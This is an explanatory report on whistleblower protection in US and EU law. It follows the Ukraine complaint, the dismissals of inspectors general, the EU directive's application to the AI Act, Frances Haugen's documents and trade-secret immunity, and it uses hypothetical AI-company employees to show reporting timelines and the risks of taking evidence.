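On 3 September the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice the executive branch treats as binding, gave Maguire a reason to withhold the complaint. The Office of Legal Counsel's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), in the version released three weeks later, argues that an urgent concern must relate to an intelligence activity under the Director's authority. It reasons that the President is not part of the intelligence community and that a diplomatic call is not an intelligence operation. Atkinson had argued that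 the Director's responsibilities included protecting elections from foreign interference. The lawyers answered that this made foreign interference a subject for the intelligence agencies to study, but did not make the President's conduct an intelligence activity. They sent the complaint to the department's Criminal Division instead.

This was a respectable reading of the statute, but it was hopeless as a safeguard because it let officials who answered to the President decide whether Congress would learn of an accusation against him. The employee also could not go directly to the committees, because the law allowed that only when an inspector general rejected a complaint or passed it on inaccurately. Atkinson had accepted this one and passed it on accurately.

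On 9 September Atkinson wrote to the committees that he had received an urgent complaint and that the Director had not forwarded it. He did not describe its contents. The law requires an inspector general to notify the committees of any unresolved dispute with the Director, and the missed deadline made this one easy to demonstrate. Adam Schiff, who chaired the House committee, subpoenaed Maguire on 13 September. Within a week the press reported that the complaint concerned the President and Ukraine. On 24 September the House opened an impeachment inquiry. The next day the White House released its record of the call, and the committees received the complaint, 23 days late. It became public on 26 September.

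The employee had not been on the call and had no recording or transcript, so the evidence stayed in the White House until political pressure led to its release. The House impeached Trump in December 2019, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

Congress later closed the gap that the lawyers had used. The intelligence authorisation act for 2022 gives inspectors general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern (Congressional Research Service, 2021). Another 2022 change dropped the requirement that the reported activity fall under the Director's authority. But if a Director failed to forward a credible complaint today, the law still would not expressly let the employee go to the committees on their own, and no court could order the Director to forward it.

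### Removing the overseers

Trump dismissed Atkinson, the intelligence inspector general, in April 2020. He gave Congress the 30 days' notice the law required but put Atkinson on leave immediately. Congress responded with a 2022 law, available on govinfo, that requires "detailed and case-specific reasons" for a removal. It also bars a president from suspending the intelligence inspector general during the notice period unless the inspector general's presence poses a threat.

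On the night of 24 January 2025 the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, without the notice or reasons these rules require. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight who had sued, partly because the President could give proper notice and dismiss them again.

The Special Counsel had stronger protection on paper, with a five-year term and removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 7 February 2025 Dellinger was dismissed by an email that gave none of these reasons. A judge restored him to office within days and ruled on 1 March that the dismissal was unlawful. On 5 March an appeals court let the dismissal take effect while the government appealed, and Dellinger dropped the case the next day. The government argued that the Constitution requires a president, who is responsible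 for the executive branch, to be able to dismiss the people who run it. If that is right, Congress cannot fully protect an overseer inside the executive branch by rewording the statute.

Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, also became acting Special Counsel on 21 March 2025, and Charles Baldis, a lawyer in the office, ran it on his behalf. The office soon reversed its position on mass dismissals of probationary workers. It had challenged them under Dellinger, but under Greer it filed a brief arguing that agencies could dismiss probationary workers for any reason the law did not forbid.

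Baldis has defended the office's impartiality, writing in Government Executive (2026) that most of its work is not partisan. His claim has some support, as the office obtained 397 favourable outcomes for employees in fiscal year 2025, down from a record 450 but still its fifth-highest total. But Dellinger was in charge for about the first five months of that year. The FAA letter shows that the office will still contradict an agency, though the delays it criticised dated largely from 2023, under another president.

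Baldis was nominated to the permanent post, and a Senate committee held a hearing for him and ten other nominees in June 2026. According to Federal News Network's *Trump administration faces bipartisan pushback as lawmakers vet a slew of nominees* (2026), no senator asked him an individual question, and Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, said the FBI had not finished his background check. In August the Senate confirmed a group of oversight nominees that apparently included him, according to Newhouse's *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate* (2026).

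Some employees have lost access to the Special Counsel's protection. A rule effective 9 March 2026 reclassifies about 50,000 federal employees whose jobs involve policy. If their managers punish them for whistleblowing, they must complain to their own agency, where the general counsel or an equivalent official decides, according to a critical commentary, National Law Review's *The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026). Mehta's *EPA Staff Challenge Suspensions Over Critical Open Letter* (2026) reported in April that fifteen Environmental Protection Agency employees had complained to the Special Counsel after the agency suspended them. The suspensions came after they signed a public "declaration of dissent". Their complaint may depend largely on whether the declaration gave evidence of lawbreaking or danger, because a general objection to the administration's policies would not meet the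 disclosure test.

The GAO, which is reviewing the Homeland Security inspector general, works for Congress and is further from the President's control. But the President nominates its head, for a 15-year term. In November 2026 more than 20 former inspectors general opposed his nominee, Eric Ueland, the deputy director of the White House budget office. The GAO had repeatedly found that office's spending freezes unlawful. Ueland told senators that he was not "a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody", according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*.

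## The European Union's whistleblower directive and the AI Act

If a US agency fails to report on an investigation, the Special Counsel tells the President and Congress, who then decide what to do. The whistleblower directive that the European Union adopted in 2019 lets the person who raised the concern take the next step. Mara, the tester in the invented example, could therefore go to the press and keep legal protection if neither her employer nor a public authority acted in time. The directive covers private companies as well as government, and since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

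A directive sets minimum standards that each of the 27 member states must write into its own law, a step known as transposition. States can exceed those standards but not fall below them. A worker with a claim against an employer therefore generally has to rely on the national law rather than the directive itself.

### The company's channel

Firms in finance and a few other regulated fields need an internal channel even if they have fewer than 50 workers. A company can hire an outside firm to run its channel. It must open the channel to its own workers but may exclude everyone else, including contractors and former staff. The directive's protection is much broader, covering contractors' employees, shareholders, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and former staff, along with colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report. So a contractor who tests AI models might have no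 internal channel but still be fully protected when reporting to the authorities.

A company that never acknowledges a report must still give feedback within three months of the end of the seven-day acknowledgement period. California's SB 53 requires monthly updates instead. Each EU member state decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports, but anonymous reporters whose employer later identifies them have the same protection as other reporters.

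A company that never replies to a report may go unpunished. The directive requires states to penalize anyone who obstructs a report, retaliates, brings vexatious lawsuits against a reporter or reveals the reporter's identity, but it does not require a penalty for failing to reply. States set the amounts and can add a fine for not replying, but the main consequence in the directive is that the worker can take the matter outside the company.

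### From the authority to the press

Each state must designate authorities to receive reports made outside the company. These authorities must acknowledge a report and give feedback on the same schedule as in Mara's case, and they must also tell the reporter the final outcome of any investigation. A state may let its authorities close a case that is clearly minor or repeats an old one, as long as they give the reporter their reasons.

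The directive protects someone who goes public if any one of these conditions holds:

- They reported to the authority, with or without trying the employer first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to the authority would bring retaliation, or would probably achieve little. The directive's examples are cases where someone may destroy the evidence or where the authority is in league with the offender.

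The employer's silence is therefore not enough by itself. The first condition also depends on the word "appropriate", which the directive does not define. A court might have to decide whether an authority's half-hearted inquiry was appropriate, and by then the worker would already have spoken to a journalist and perhaps lost the job.

### Dismissals and documents

A worker who claims retaliation has to establish that they made a report or disclosure and that they suffered some harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had "duly justified grounds". An engineer dismissed six weeks after her report would not need to prove the company's motive, but the company could still win if it showed, for example, that it had put her on a redundancy list before she reported anything. The directive also requires states to make interim relief available,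 which can matter more than the final judgment to a worker who needs income during the case.

Under the directive, reporters are not liable for how they obtained information unless obtaining it was itself a crime. An engineer who copies an incident log that she can open as part of her job would normally be protected, even if her contract forbids copying. If she hacks into a colleague's account, ordinary criminal law applies. In the United States, courts mostly decide case by case whether an employee was entitled to take documents.

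A second condition is that the reporter must have reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing the information was necessary to reveal the breach. If so, the protection extends to lawsuits over defamation, copyright, data protection and trade secrets. Handing over the log would probably meet this condition, but handing over the company's whole codebase probably wouldn't. States must also penalise people who knowingly report false information.

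### How the AI Act came under the directive

Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the whistleblower directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of those who report them. The article has no start date of its own, so it applies from the Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026.

That date stayed the same when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act. The regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows Article 87 and the general date unchanged. Lawmakers did postpone most of the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. The delay affects whistleblowers indirectly, because a company can hardly break those rules before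 they apply. At most, a worker could argue that a future breach is "very likely to occur", which the directive also covers.

The law firm Steptoe confirmed in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that lawmakers did not postpone the duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. Those duties have applied since August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then.

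The directive has an annex that lists the EU laws it covers. Lawmakers have repeatedly added new laws to the annex, including the rules on crypto-assets and on greenhouse gases, but they did not add the AI Act. The 2026 regulation amended three other laws and left the directive unchanged. A national whistleblower law that copies the annex could therefore omit the AI Act until that country's parliament updates it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, advises potential whistleblowers to get legal guidance because some member states may lag behind.

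### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, opened an online tool for whistleblowers on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). It is open to anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of other AI systems that the Office supervises. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people can report anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets them answer the Office's follow-up questions and check on progress without giving a name. Members of the public can use a separate complaints tool, which is not anonymous, according to the Latvian central bank, Latvijas Banka.

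The Office has promised to confirm receipt within seven working days and to tell the reporter within fourteen whether the case falls within its powers. Feedback should follow within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, sets out these commitments and notes that confidentiality was the main safeguard for people who used the tool in its first eight months, until August 2026.

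These promises are voluntary because the directive's deadlines bind "competent authorities", which it defines as national ones, and the AI Office is an EU body. In *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, praises the Office for adopting the directive's confidentiality standards anyway, and calls this unprecedented at EU level. According to the group, three designated staff receive all the reports and need the reporter's consent to share identifying details. AIWI gave some advice on the tool's policies, so it isn't a neutral judge, but it also warns that the Office has yet to prove it can enforce the law.

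The AI Act also does not oblige the Office to investigate what a whistleblower sends, but it gives the Office strong powers if it chooses to. The Commission can demand documents from a provider, get access to the model, including its source code, for testing, and ask the company to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or holding back the documents. A whistleblower who cannot safely copy a safety report can instead tell the Office that it exists, and the Office can order the company to produce it.

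The Commission's page on the tool has no figures on its use. Member states are supposed to send the Commission yearly counts of reports and investigations, if they have them, but these cover only reports to national authorities.

### Nine months from the first report

Suppose Jonas is an engineer in the Munich office of a company that provides a general-purpose AI model. In December 2026, intruders copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The company has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of such models can comply with the AI Act. Signatories have five days to report such a theft to the AI Office, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and summarises the laws on them. Jonas discovers that his company never reported the theft.

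1. **4 January 2027.** Jonas reports the breach through the company's internal channel.
2. **11 January.** The company should have acknowledged his report by now, but he hears nothing.
3. **11 April.** The company owed him feedback by this date and hasn't sent any. Jonas cannot yet count on protection if he goes to the press, because he has told only his employer.
4. **12 April.** He reports to the AI Office through its tool, and to the German authority as well.
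5. **19 to 30 April.** The German authority must acknowledge his report by 19 April. The AI Office has promised to do so by 21 April, and to tell him by 30 April whether it can take the case.
6. **12 July.** The normal three months run out. If nobody has taken appropriate action, and the authority has no good reason for needing longer, Jonas can go public with protection.
7. **12 October.** The three months become six if the authority can justify the extension. After this date it has no more time to claim.

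Jonas could have gone straight to the German authority on 4 January, which would have moved the normal date for going public up to 4 April. The directive requires states to encourage internal reporting first, but only where the company can deal with the problem and the worker sees no risk of retaliation. A daring lawyer might argue that Jonas could go public the day after his outside report, because the text allows it once either the employer's deadline or the authority's has expired. That reading would make the authority's deadline pointless, and Jonas would be unwise to risk his career on it.

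He might do better to argue that the theft is an imminent danger, which would free him from waiting. Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model, so the theft fits the phrase "risk of irreversible damage" fairly well. But he would still have to persuade a court that the danger was real, possibly without knowing who has the weights.

Jonas reports to both the German authority and the AI Office because of a gap between the two laws. The German authority has legal deadlines, but it can do little except pass his report along because the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office can act on the breach but has no legal deadlines. The directive protects people who report to EU bodies from retaliation on the same terms as those who report to national authorities. It is less clear that silence from the AI Office alone would entitle Jonas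 to go public, because that condition refers to external reports, which the directive defines as reports to national authorities. A court might well read the condition more broadly, but reporting to both means he does not have to rely on that.

### Lawful dangers, uneven laws and staff abroad

The directive mostly does not cover dangers that break no rule, although it defines a breach as either illegal conduct or conduct that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules. A company that arranged its training runs to stay just below a legal threshold might commit the second kind of breach. But the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market, so Mara might find that her company had not violated the Act by running an internal model unmonitored. The directive would still protect her if she had reasonable grounds to believe that it had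 violated the Act.

AIWI quotes the Commission as also welcoming information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". This covers more than the directive protects, so someone could send the AI Office a well-founded warning about a lawful danger and have no claim under the directive if their employer found out. People in other industries have also criticized the directive's scope. Many of those consulted for *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*, by the EESC, an EU advisory committee, considered it too narrow, especially on social and workplace matters.

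National law is the next difficulty. Only three states had fully adopted the rules by the December 2021 deadline, according to Courthouse News. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined five others for being late, and eucrim's *ECJ Ordered Several Member States to Financial Penalties* puts Germany's share at €34 million. All 27 now have a law, but none fully complies, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). It adds that the Commission has taken enforcement action over late adoption but not over what the laws contain. According to a summary on JD Supra, the Commission's own 2024 report found weaknesses in the scope, the conditions for protection, the exemptions from liability and the penalties, which are the parts someone in Jonas's position would need most.

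The Commission has been late as well. That report was due in December 2023 and came out the following July, and a fuller evaluation due in December 2025 was still under way in April 2026. NEIWA (2026), a network of European whistleblowing authorities, asked in the consultation for targeted amendments on scope and enforcement. Nowers and Terracol (2026) warned in *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* that the outcome of reopening the directive was "far from guaranteed".

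The largest gap for the AI industry is geographical. The AI Act binds any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, but according to METR and AIWI, protection from retaliation depends on an employment contract under EU law. A colleague of Jonas's in San Francisco could send the AI Office the same report and have no European remedy if the company fired her. Signatories of the Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have committed to a healthy "risk culture", and one example the Code gives is not retaliating against employees who take information about systemic risks to the authorities. She could cite that commitment but probably couldn't sue over it. Her best protection would be the tool's anonymity, which would protect her less if only a few people at the company knew about the theft.

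## Frances Haugen's documents and the law on keeping evidence

Jonas's colleague in San Francisco could tell the AI Office about the stolen model without giving her name, but somebody would eventually want proof. The European directive usually excuses a whistleblower who copied the proof at work. American law has no general rule like that, so an employee who leaves with documents can interest a regulator and still be sued by the employer. Frances Haugen took that risk in 2021 when she copied thousands of pages of internal research at Facebook.

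### Where the Facebook documents went

Haugen, a data scientist, joined Facebook's civic integrity unit, which dealt with misinformation around elections. Her friend Leslie Fine said Haugen felt her efforts to fix the company's problems were going nowhere, according to Business Report's *This is how Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen took documents from Facebook*. Before leaving in May 2021, Haugen used her phone to photograph 22,000 pages of internal documents, according to Duke Today's *Facebook Whistleblower to Students* (2023). She told *60 Minutes* that she wanted to "get out enough that no one can question that this is real" (quoted in Snopes, 2021).

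Facebook still had the originals. Haugen's copies went to four kinds of recipient, partly through her lawyers at the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, got the fullest set. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints there on behalf of "our anonymous client", CBS News reported. The complaints dealt with political division, teenagers' mental health and human trafficking, which the SEC does not regulate, but they alleged that Facebook had misled its investors about these things (Hendrix, 2021, *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC*). Misleading investors is illegal, so the lawyers could report a danger as a breach of law even if the danger itself was lawful. Two years later the SEC had still not announced a case.

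Congress received versions of the documents with names blacked out. On 5 October 2021, two days after Haugen revealed her identity on television, she testified to a Senate subcommittee, where members of both parties praised her. In February 2022, senators introduced a bill on children's online safety. It passed the Senate in 2024 and stalled in the House.

Five state attorneys general also had some of the documents, according to Fortune (2021). That November, all five helped lead a group of states that opened an investigation into Instagram's effects on children, and in October 2023 more than 40 states sued the company, by then called Meta. Haugen probably deserves only part of the credit, because 44 attorneys general had urged Facebook to drop its plan for a children's version of Instagram months before she went public, and state investigators can demand documents themselves.

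The press moved fastest. Haugen met Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal in December 2020, and the Journal began publishing a series of 11 major articles on 13 September 2021, according to a New York Times column reprinted in the Deccan Herald. Facebook paused its children's Instagram project two weeks later. Haugen then gave documents to seventeen other American news organisations and several in Europe, Columbia Journalism Review reported.

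Facebook described Haugen as a low-level employee who lacked direct knowledge of the subject. This would have been a strong reply if she had only her memory of meetings, but it did little damage because reporters and senators could read the research themselves. Haugen told her audience at Duke that a lot of people had been "ringing the alarm bell for ten years", but that she was able to validate it.

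Few whistleblowers should expect to fare as well as Haugen did. The Markup (2021) noted that leakers rarely end up calmly testifying before Congress, and that Edward Snowden, who exposed American surveillance programmes, fled to Moscow. TIME reported that Haugen had already left her job and that a cryptocurrency investment had paid off. Facebook's head of safety told senators that the company would not retaliate against the whistleblower for speaking to the Senate. That promise did not cover her disclosures to the Journal, but Facebook never sued her.

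### What the SEC owes a tipster

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Anyone can send a tip about a possible breach of federal securities law, whether or not they work for the company. Tipsters can stay anonymous if a lawyer files for them, as Haugen's lawyers did, but they must identify themselves to the SEC before it pays them. If original information from a tipster leads to a case with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC pays 10% to 30% of the money collected. In fiscal year 2024 it awarded $255 million to 47 people.

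The law doesn't oblige the SEC to investigate a tip, and it sets no deadline for a reply. Tipsters receive a reference number and may then hear nothing for years, because the SEC keeps its investigations confidential. If a case ends in large enough sanctions, the SEC posts a notice, and tipsters have 90 days to claim a share of the money. The SEC must decide each claim, and a claimant it turns down can appeal to a federal court. It has no similar duty to respond to tipsters about the danger they reported.

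The SEC has decent reasons for not telling people what it does with their tips. News of an open investigation could reach the company, or ruin people who turn out to be innocent. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, more than half of them from two people, and a duty to send a reasoned reply to every tip would take investigators away from the good ones. Still, a worker who wants to know whether anyone has looked at a danger learns more from the US Special Counsel, who must at least say yes or no.

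An employee whose employer retaliates over a tip can sue for reinstatement and double back pay. In 2018 the Supreme Court limited these remedies to people who have reported to the SEC. Someone who told only a manager has to rely on an older law with weaker remedies. An SEC rule also bars companies from using contracts to stop people from contacting the agency.

### Who controls the record

Evidence custody covers who holds the records that support a concern, on what devices, and whether lawfully. Without records, a concern is one person's word against the company's. The company usually has the advantage because it owns the accounts and devices, decides how long to keep logs, and, after dismissing an employee, can reconstruct what they did. Thomson Reuters' *Trade Secret Claims in Employment Litigation* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists what an employer's forensic expert may examine: emails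 to personal addresses, traces of USB drives, cloud storage, phones, and records of who entered the office.

The main counterweight is a company's duty to keep relevant records once a lawsuit or an official investigation is reasonably foreseeable. K&L Gates' *Case Summaries* describes a 2014 case in which Wal-Mart had fired a worker for leaving a gate unlocked, which the worker denied. A manager claimed to have watched footage that proved the worker had done it, but did not keep the footage. The court held that Wal-Mart should have kept it, partly because a federal agency was already investigating the worker's discrimination complaints, and that the loss had harmed the worker's case.

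Courts can also sanction companies years later for deliberately destroying evidence. In a trade secret dispute between FinancialApps and Envestnet that dated from 2019, the defendants destroyed log files six days after FinancialApps sued. The logs would have shown who had access to the secrets, and keeping them would have cost almost nothing. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2026) reports that a Delaware court sanctioned the defendants in December 2025. The court was willing to infer bad faith from the circumstances. Such an inference matters because under the federal rules a judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were damaging only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

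These rules give Mara, the tester in the invented example, limited help, because an internal warning that a model is running unmonitored does not necessarily make a lawsuit foreseeable. If it doesn't, the company could let the logs expire on their normal schedule without breaking any rule, even though the logs were the only way to find out whether she was right.

Some courts can order a party to preserve evidence before a lawsuit begins. In New Jersey, a person who cannot yet sue can ask a judge for such an order, as the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Ivonne Saavedra* (2015) explains. The applicant has to show a real risk that the evidence will disappear and that something outside their control prevents them from suing immediately.

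### The trade secret immunity

Much of what an employee would want to keep as proof is also a trade secret. The federal immunity that Congress added in 2016, section 1833(b) of Title 18 in the text on govinfo, protects individuals from criminal and civil liability under every federal and state trade secret law. It applies in these situations:

- **Reports.** The person discloses the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer. They must do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". Before 2016 the official's agency had to have authority over the violation, and that condition has gone.
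- **Court filings.** The person puts the secret in a complaint or another document that they file under seal.
- **Retaliation lawsuits.** Someone who sues an employer for punishing a report can give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, again under seal.

Contractors and consultants count as employees. In confidentiality agreements, employers must mention the immunity or refer to a policy on reporting. An employer that does neither can still sue a worker it never notified, but it cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that worker under the federal trade secret law.

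If the Facebook documents contained trade secrets, Haugen's complaints to the SEC and her dealings with state attorneys general fitted this immunity well. Her disclosures to the Journal did not, because a journalist is neither an official nor a lawyer. The immunity also would not cover any trade secrets in Jonas's colleague's report to the AI Office in Brussels, because the office is not an American government body.

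The immunity covers disclosing a secret but does not address other claims a company might bring, such as breach of contract. It also does not protect a person who breaks into files they had no right to open.

Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurer Unum who had worked there since 1985, encountered some of these limits in 2016. In September, company lawyers interviewed him in an internal investigation of how Unum handled claims. Over the next eight days, security cameras recorded him leaving the office with boxes and bags of documents. He also took his work laptop, which he returned in October. He gave documents to his lawyer, who copied them, and Unum sued.

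In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case on the basis of the immunity. Loftus had not filed a lawsuit of his own, and the judge could not tell what he had taken, whether all of it had gone to his lawyer or what else he might plan to do with it. The immunity does not cover conversion, a claim for wrongfully taking control of someone's property, and the judge found that Unum would probably win on that claim. He gave Loftus one day to deliver everything to the court and ordered him and his lawyer to destroy their copies.

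Loftus lost, but the order was fairly even-handed about the evidence. Unum had to copy the laptop's contents and hand them to the court too, and both sides had to prepare an index, so neither could quietly get rid of anything. If Loftus sued, he could request the documents through ordinary discovery. But he had to go through a federal lawsuit to get this result, and an employee without savings might have given up.

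CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) argues that this gets the law wrong. Immunity should spare whistleblowers the lawsuit itself, as it does for police officers who make reasonable mistakes, so judges should settle the question as early as possible. This is persuasive about the purpose of the law, but the word "solely" makes the immunity depend on the employee's motive, which a judge can't know from two competing stories alone.

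Employees do better when a lawsuit already exists. In *Christian v. Lannett* (2018), a former employee had given her lawyers documents under a court's discovery order, which requires parties to a lawsuit to share relevant evidence. The court accepted that the immunity covered this (Seyfarth Shaw, 2018). But an existing lawsuit may not protect an employee who took too much. Young, an employee of the cement producer Argos, had copied documents and filed a whistleblower action. The court focused on Argos's allegation that much of the material was unrelated to that action, according to a summary on Mondaq.

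### When an employer fires someone for taking documents

The immunity only protects against claims of misusing secrets. Whether an employer may fire someone for taking documents is a separate question, which judges decide by weighing the circumstances. Most of the leading cases concern discrimination, but they are the best available guide to how a court would treat a safety tester who took documents.

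Kathleen Niswander was a claims adjuster who worked from home for the Cincinnati Insurance Company. She joined a lawsuit that accused the company of paying women less, and came to believe that her supervisor was retaliating against her. When her lawyers asked for any helpful documents, she found none about pay. She sent them claim files instead, with policyholders' private information in them, because the files reminded her of incidents of retaliation. The company fired her. In the Sixth Circuit's *Niswander v. Cincinnati Ins Co* (2008), a federal appeals court set out six factors for deciding whether she had acted reasonably:

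1. **How she got the documents.** She had them at home for her work, which helped her a little. But she had searched through them for evidence, and the judges contrasted her with a man who came across proof of age discrimination on his company computer.
2. **Who received them.** She gave them only to her lawyers, which also helped.
3. **What was in them.** They held strangers' confidential information and did not themselves show any retaliation.
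4. **Why she handed them over.** She wanted to jog her memory. The company's own request for documents covered only the pay claim.
5. **What the company's policy said.** Her employer's rules expressly forbade disclosure.
6. **Whether she had another way.** She could have written notes about the incidents.

The employee lost her case. The judges worried that too much protection would reward workers for stockpiling confidential papers in case they ever felt wronged, and that too little would give employers a lawful excuse to fire people who complain. They also said the analysis would have been different if the documents had reasonably supported her pay claim, or if she had reasonably believed they did.

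Joyce Quinlan won after taking far more documents. She was the head of human resources at Curtiss-Wright, an engineering company, and sued it for sex discrimination. Without telling her lawyer, she copied more than 1,800 pages of company files, some containing colleagues' personal and financial details. She later copied her boss's performance appraisal, which her lawyers used while questioning him under oath. The company fired her.

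In 2010 the New Jersey Supreme Court adopted a longer version of the Niswander test, with added factors such as the strength of the employee's reason for copying a document and the broad purposes of the state's discrimination law. By a vote of 5 to 2 it restored the jury's verdict for Quinlan, including punitive damages. According to a summary on Mondaq, the law did not protect her copying but did protect her lawyers' use of the appraisal in the case. Curtiss-Wright could therefore have fired her for taking the files, but not for using one of them to pursue her claim, and the jury had to decide which was the reason. The court warned that "the risk of self-help is high".

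Proskauer (2010), a law firm that represents employers, called the test "murky". Five years later that uncertainty mattered more, because a worker faced prison. Ivonne Saavedra, a clerk at a New Jersey school board, had sued over discrimination, and her lawyer gave the board 367 confidential student records that she had taken. At least 69 were allegedly originals rather than copies. The board told a prosecutor, and a grand jury indicted her for theft and official misconduct. The New Jersey Supreme Court let the prosecution continue because the Quinlan ruling gave no immunity from criminal law, but said Saavedra could still argue at trial that she honestly believed she had a right to the papers. One judge, Barry Albin, would have dismissed the indictment because a reasonable person "will not know in advance the line separating lawful from unlawful conduct".

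Albin had a point. A test with six or seven factors gives a judge room to be fair afterward, but the worker has to decide what to do beforehand, often in a hurry and without a lawyer.

### Safety tests, model designs and incident logs

An AI company can plausibly claim almost everything a safety researcher sees as a trade secret. A safety evaluation would show rivals what a model can do and how the company tests it. Incident logs may contain customers' data and the company's code. Some of this material is also dangerous. A report on how far a model can help somebody make a biological weapon may include the weapon-making information the model gave.

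In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets, according to JD Supra's *January Trade Secrets Litigation Brief*. Google's contracts required staff to hold confidential information in "strict confidence" and keep no copies after they left, according to Fisher Phillips, and the terms at other AI companies are probably similar. A tester who sends a log to a regulator is doing something very different from what Ding did. To violate the theft statute, a person must intend to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and must intend or know that the theft will injure the owner. But a company that discovers missing files doesn't know at first whether someone took them to report a problem or to steal a trade secret.

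For AI, the more serious problem is that the immunity requires the person to suspect a violation of law, though the suspicion can be wrong. If Mara gives the logs to a federal official because she thinks the model is dangerous, but does not think that running it is illegal, the section's wording does not cover her, though it would if she reported a trivial breach of a record-keeping rule. A company might well be ashamed to sue someone for warning the government about a weapon risk, but she would have to rely on that.

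Lawyers can narrow this gap with the method Haugen's lawyers used. If a company tells investors or customers that it monitors its models but doesn't, it may have deceived them, and deception is illegal in many settings. This works only if the company has made a false statement, so it doesn't help staff at a company that has promised nothing. Silence about a danger is harder to challenge.

Katyal argues for whistleblowing as a counterweight to trade secrecy in AI, because courts have protected secrecy even when the stakes were high, denying defendants the source code of software that helped convict them. Her examples come from civil rights, where discrimination is already illegal. The case for extending the immunity to dangers that no law covers is at least as strong, but Congress would have to choose a new test, and "solely for the purpose of reporting a danger" would protect many people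 who were honestly mistaken about the danger.

Keeping the requirement that disclosures be made in confidence would make such a change easier to accept, because an official can receive a hazardous test result without spreading it as a newspaper would. Some employees may not need to take documents, because the SEC, like the AI Office, can demand a report once it knows the report exists, unless the company has already destroyed it.

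### Services that hold or check a concern

Some organisations try to help insiders before any official is involved. In 2012 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed an escrow for allegations, in which a neutral party would hold a person's accusation and pass it on only if someone else made a matching one. Callisto, a nonprofit, built a system like this for students reporting sexual assault. Psst, a nonprofit that serves technology workers among others, offers an encrypted "safe" where people can store concerns, and has lawyers who look for people describing the same problem.

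This helps with the fear of going first, and a dated deposit can show that someone raised a concern before the company dismissed them. Its legal protection is less certain. The federal immunity covers disclosures to a lawyer, so material sent to an organisation's lawyers is better protected than material uploaded to its website. A deposit that waits for a match may also fail the test of purpose, because the person has not yet decided to report anything. The judge in Loftus's case was unsympathetic to keeping documents for a lawsuit that nobody had filed, and he ordered the lawyer's copies destroyed along with the client's. A store of secrets from several AI companies would also be an attractive target for thieves.

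Before Haugen went public, her lawyers at Whistleblower Aid had a plan for releasing her material, according to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry. AIWI's own service, Third Opinion, avoids holding documents. It lets an insider put a question anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information. Mara could ask whether missing monitoring records normally mean that nobody is monitoring a model. If the experts told her that companies often store such records elsewhere, she might drop the matter or ask her manager a better question. If they were alarmed, she would have more reason to report it, but the logs would still be on the company's servers.

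## OpenAI's exit agreements and the complaint to the SEC

Mara still worked for the company she was worried about. Former employees can often speak more freely because they can't be fired, but many signed a contract when they left that limits what they can say. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and told them they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused.

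### What departing staff had to sign

OpenAI pays its employees partly in equity, which "vests", or becomes theirs, over time. Under the founding documents of the company that held this equity, anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose even the vested part. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over things that have already happened. OpenAI's version contained a good deal more, according to the extracts in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong:

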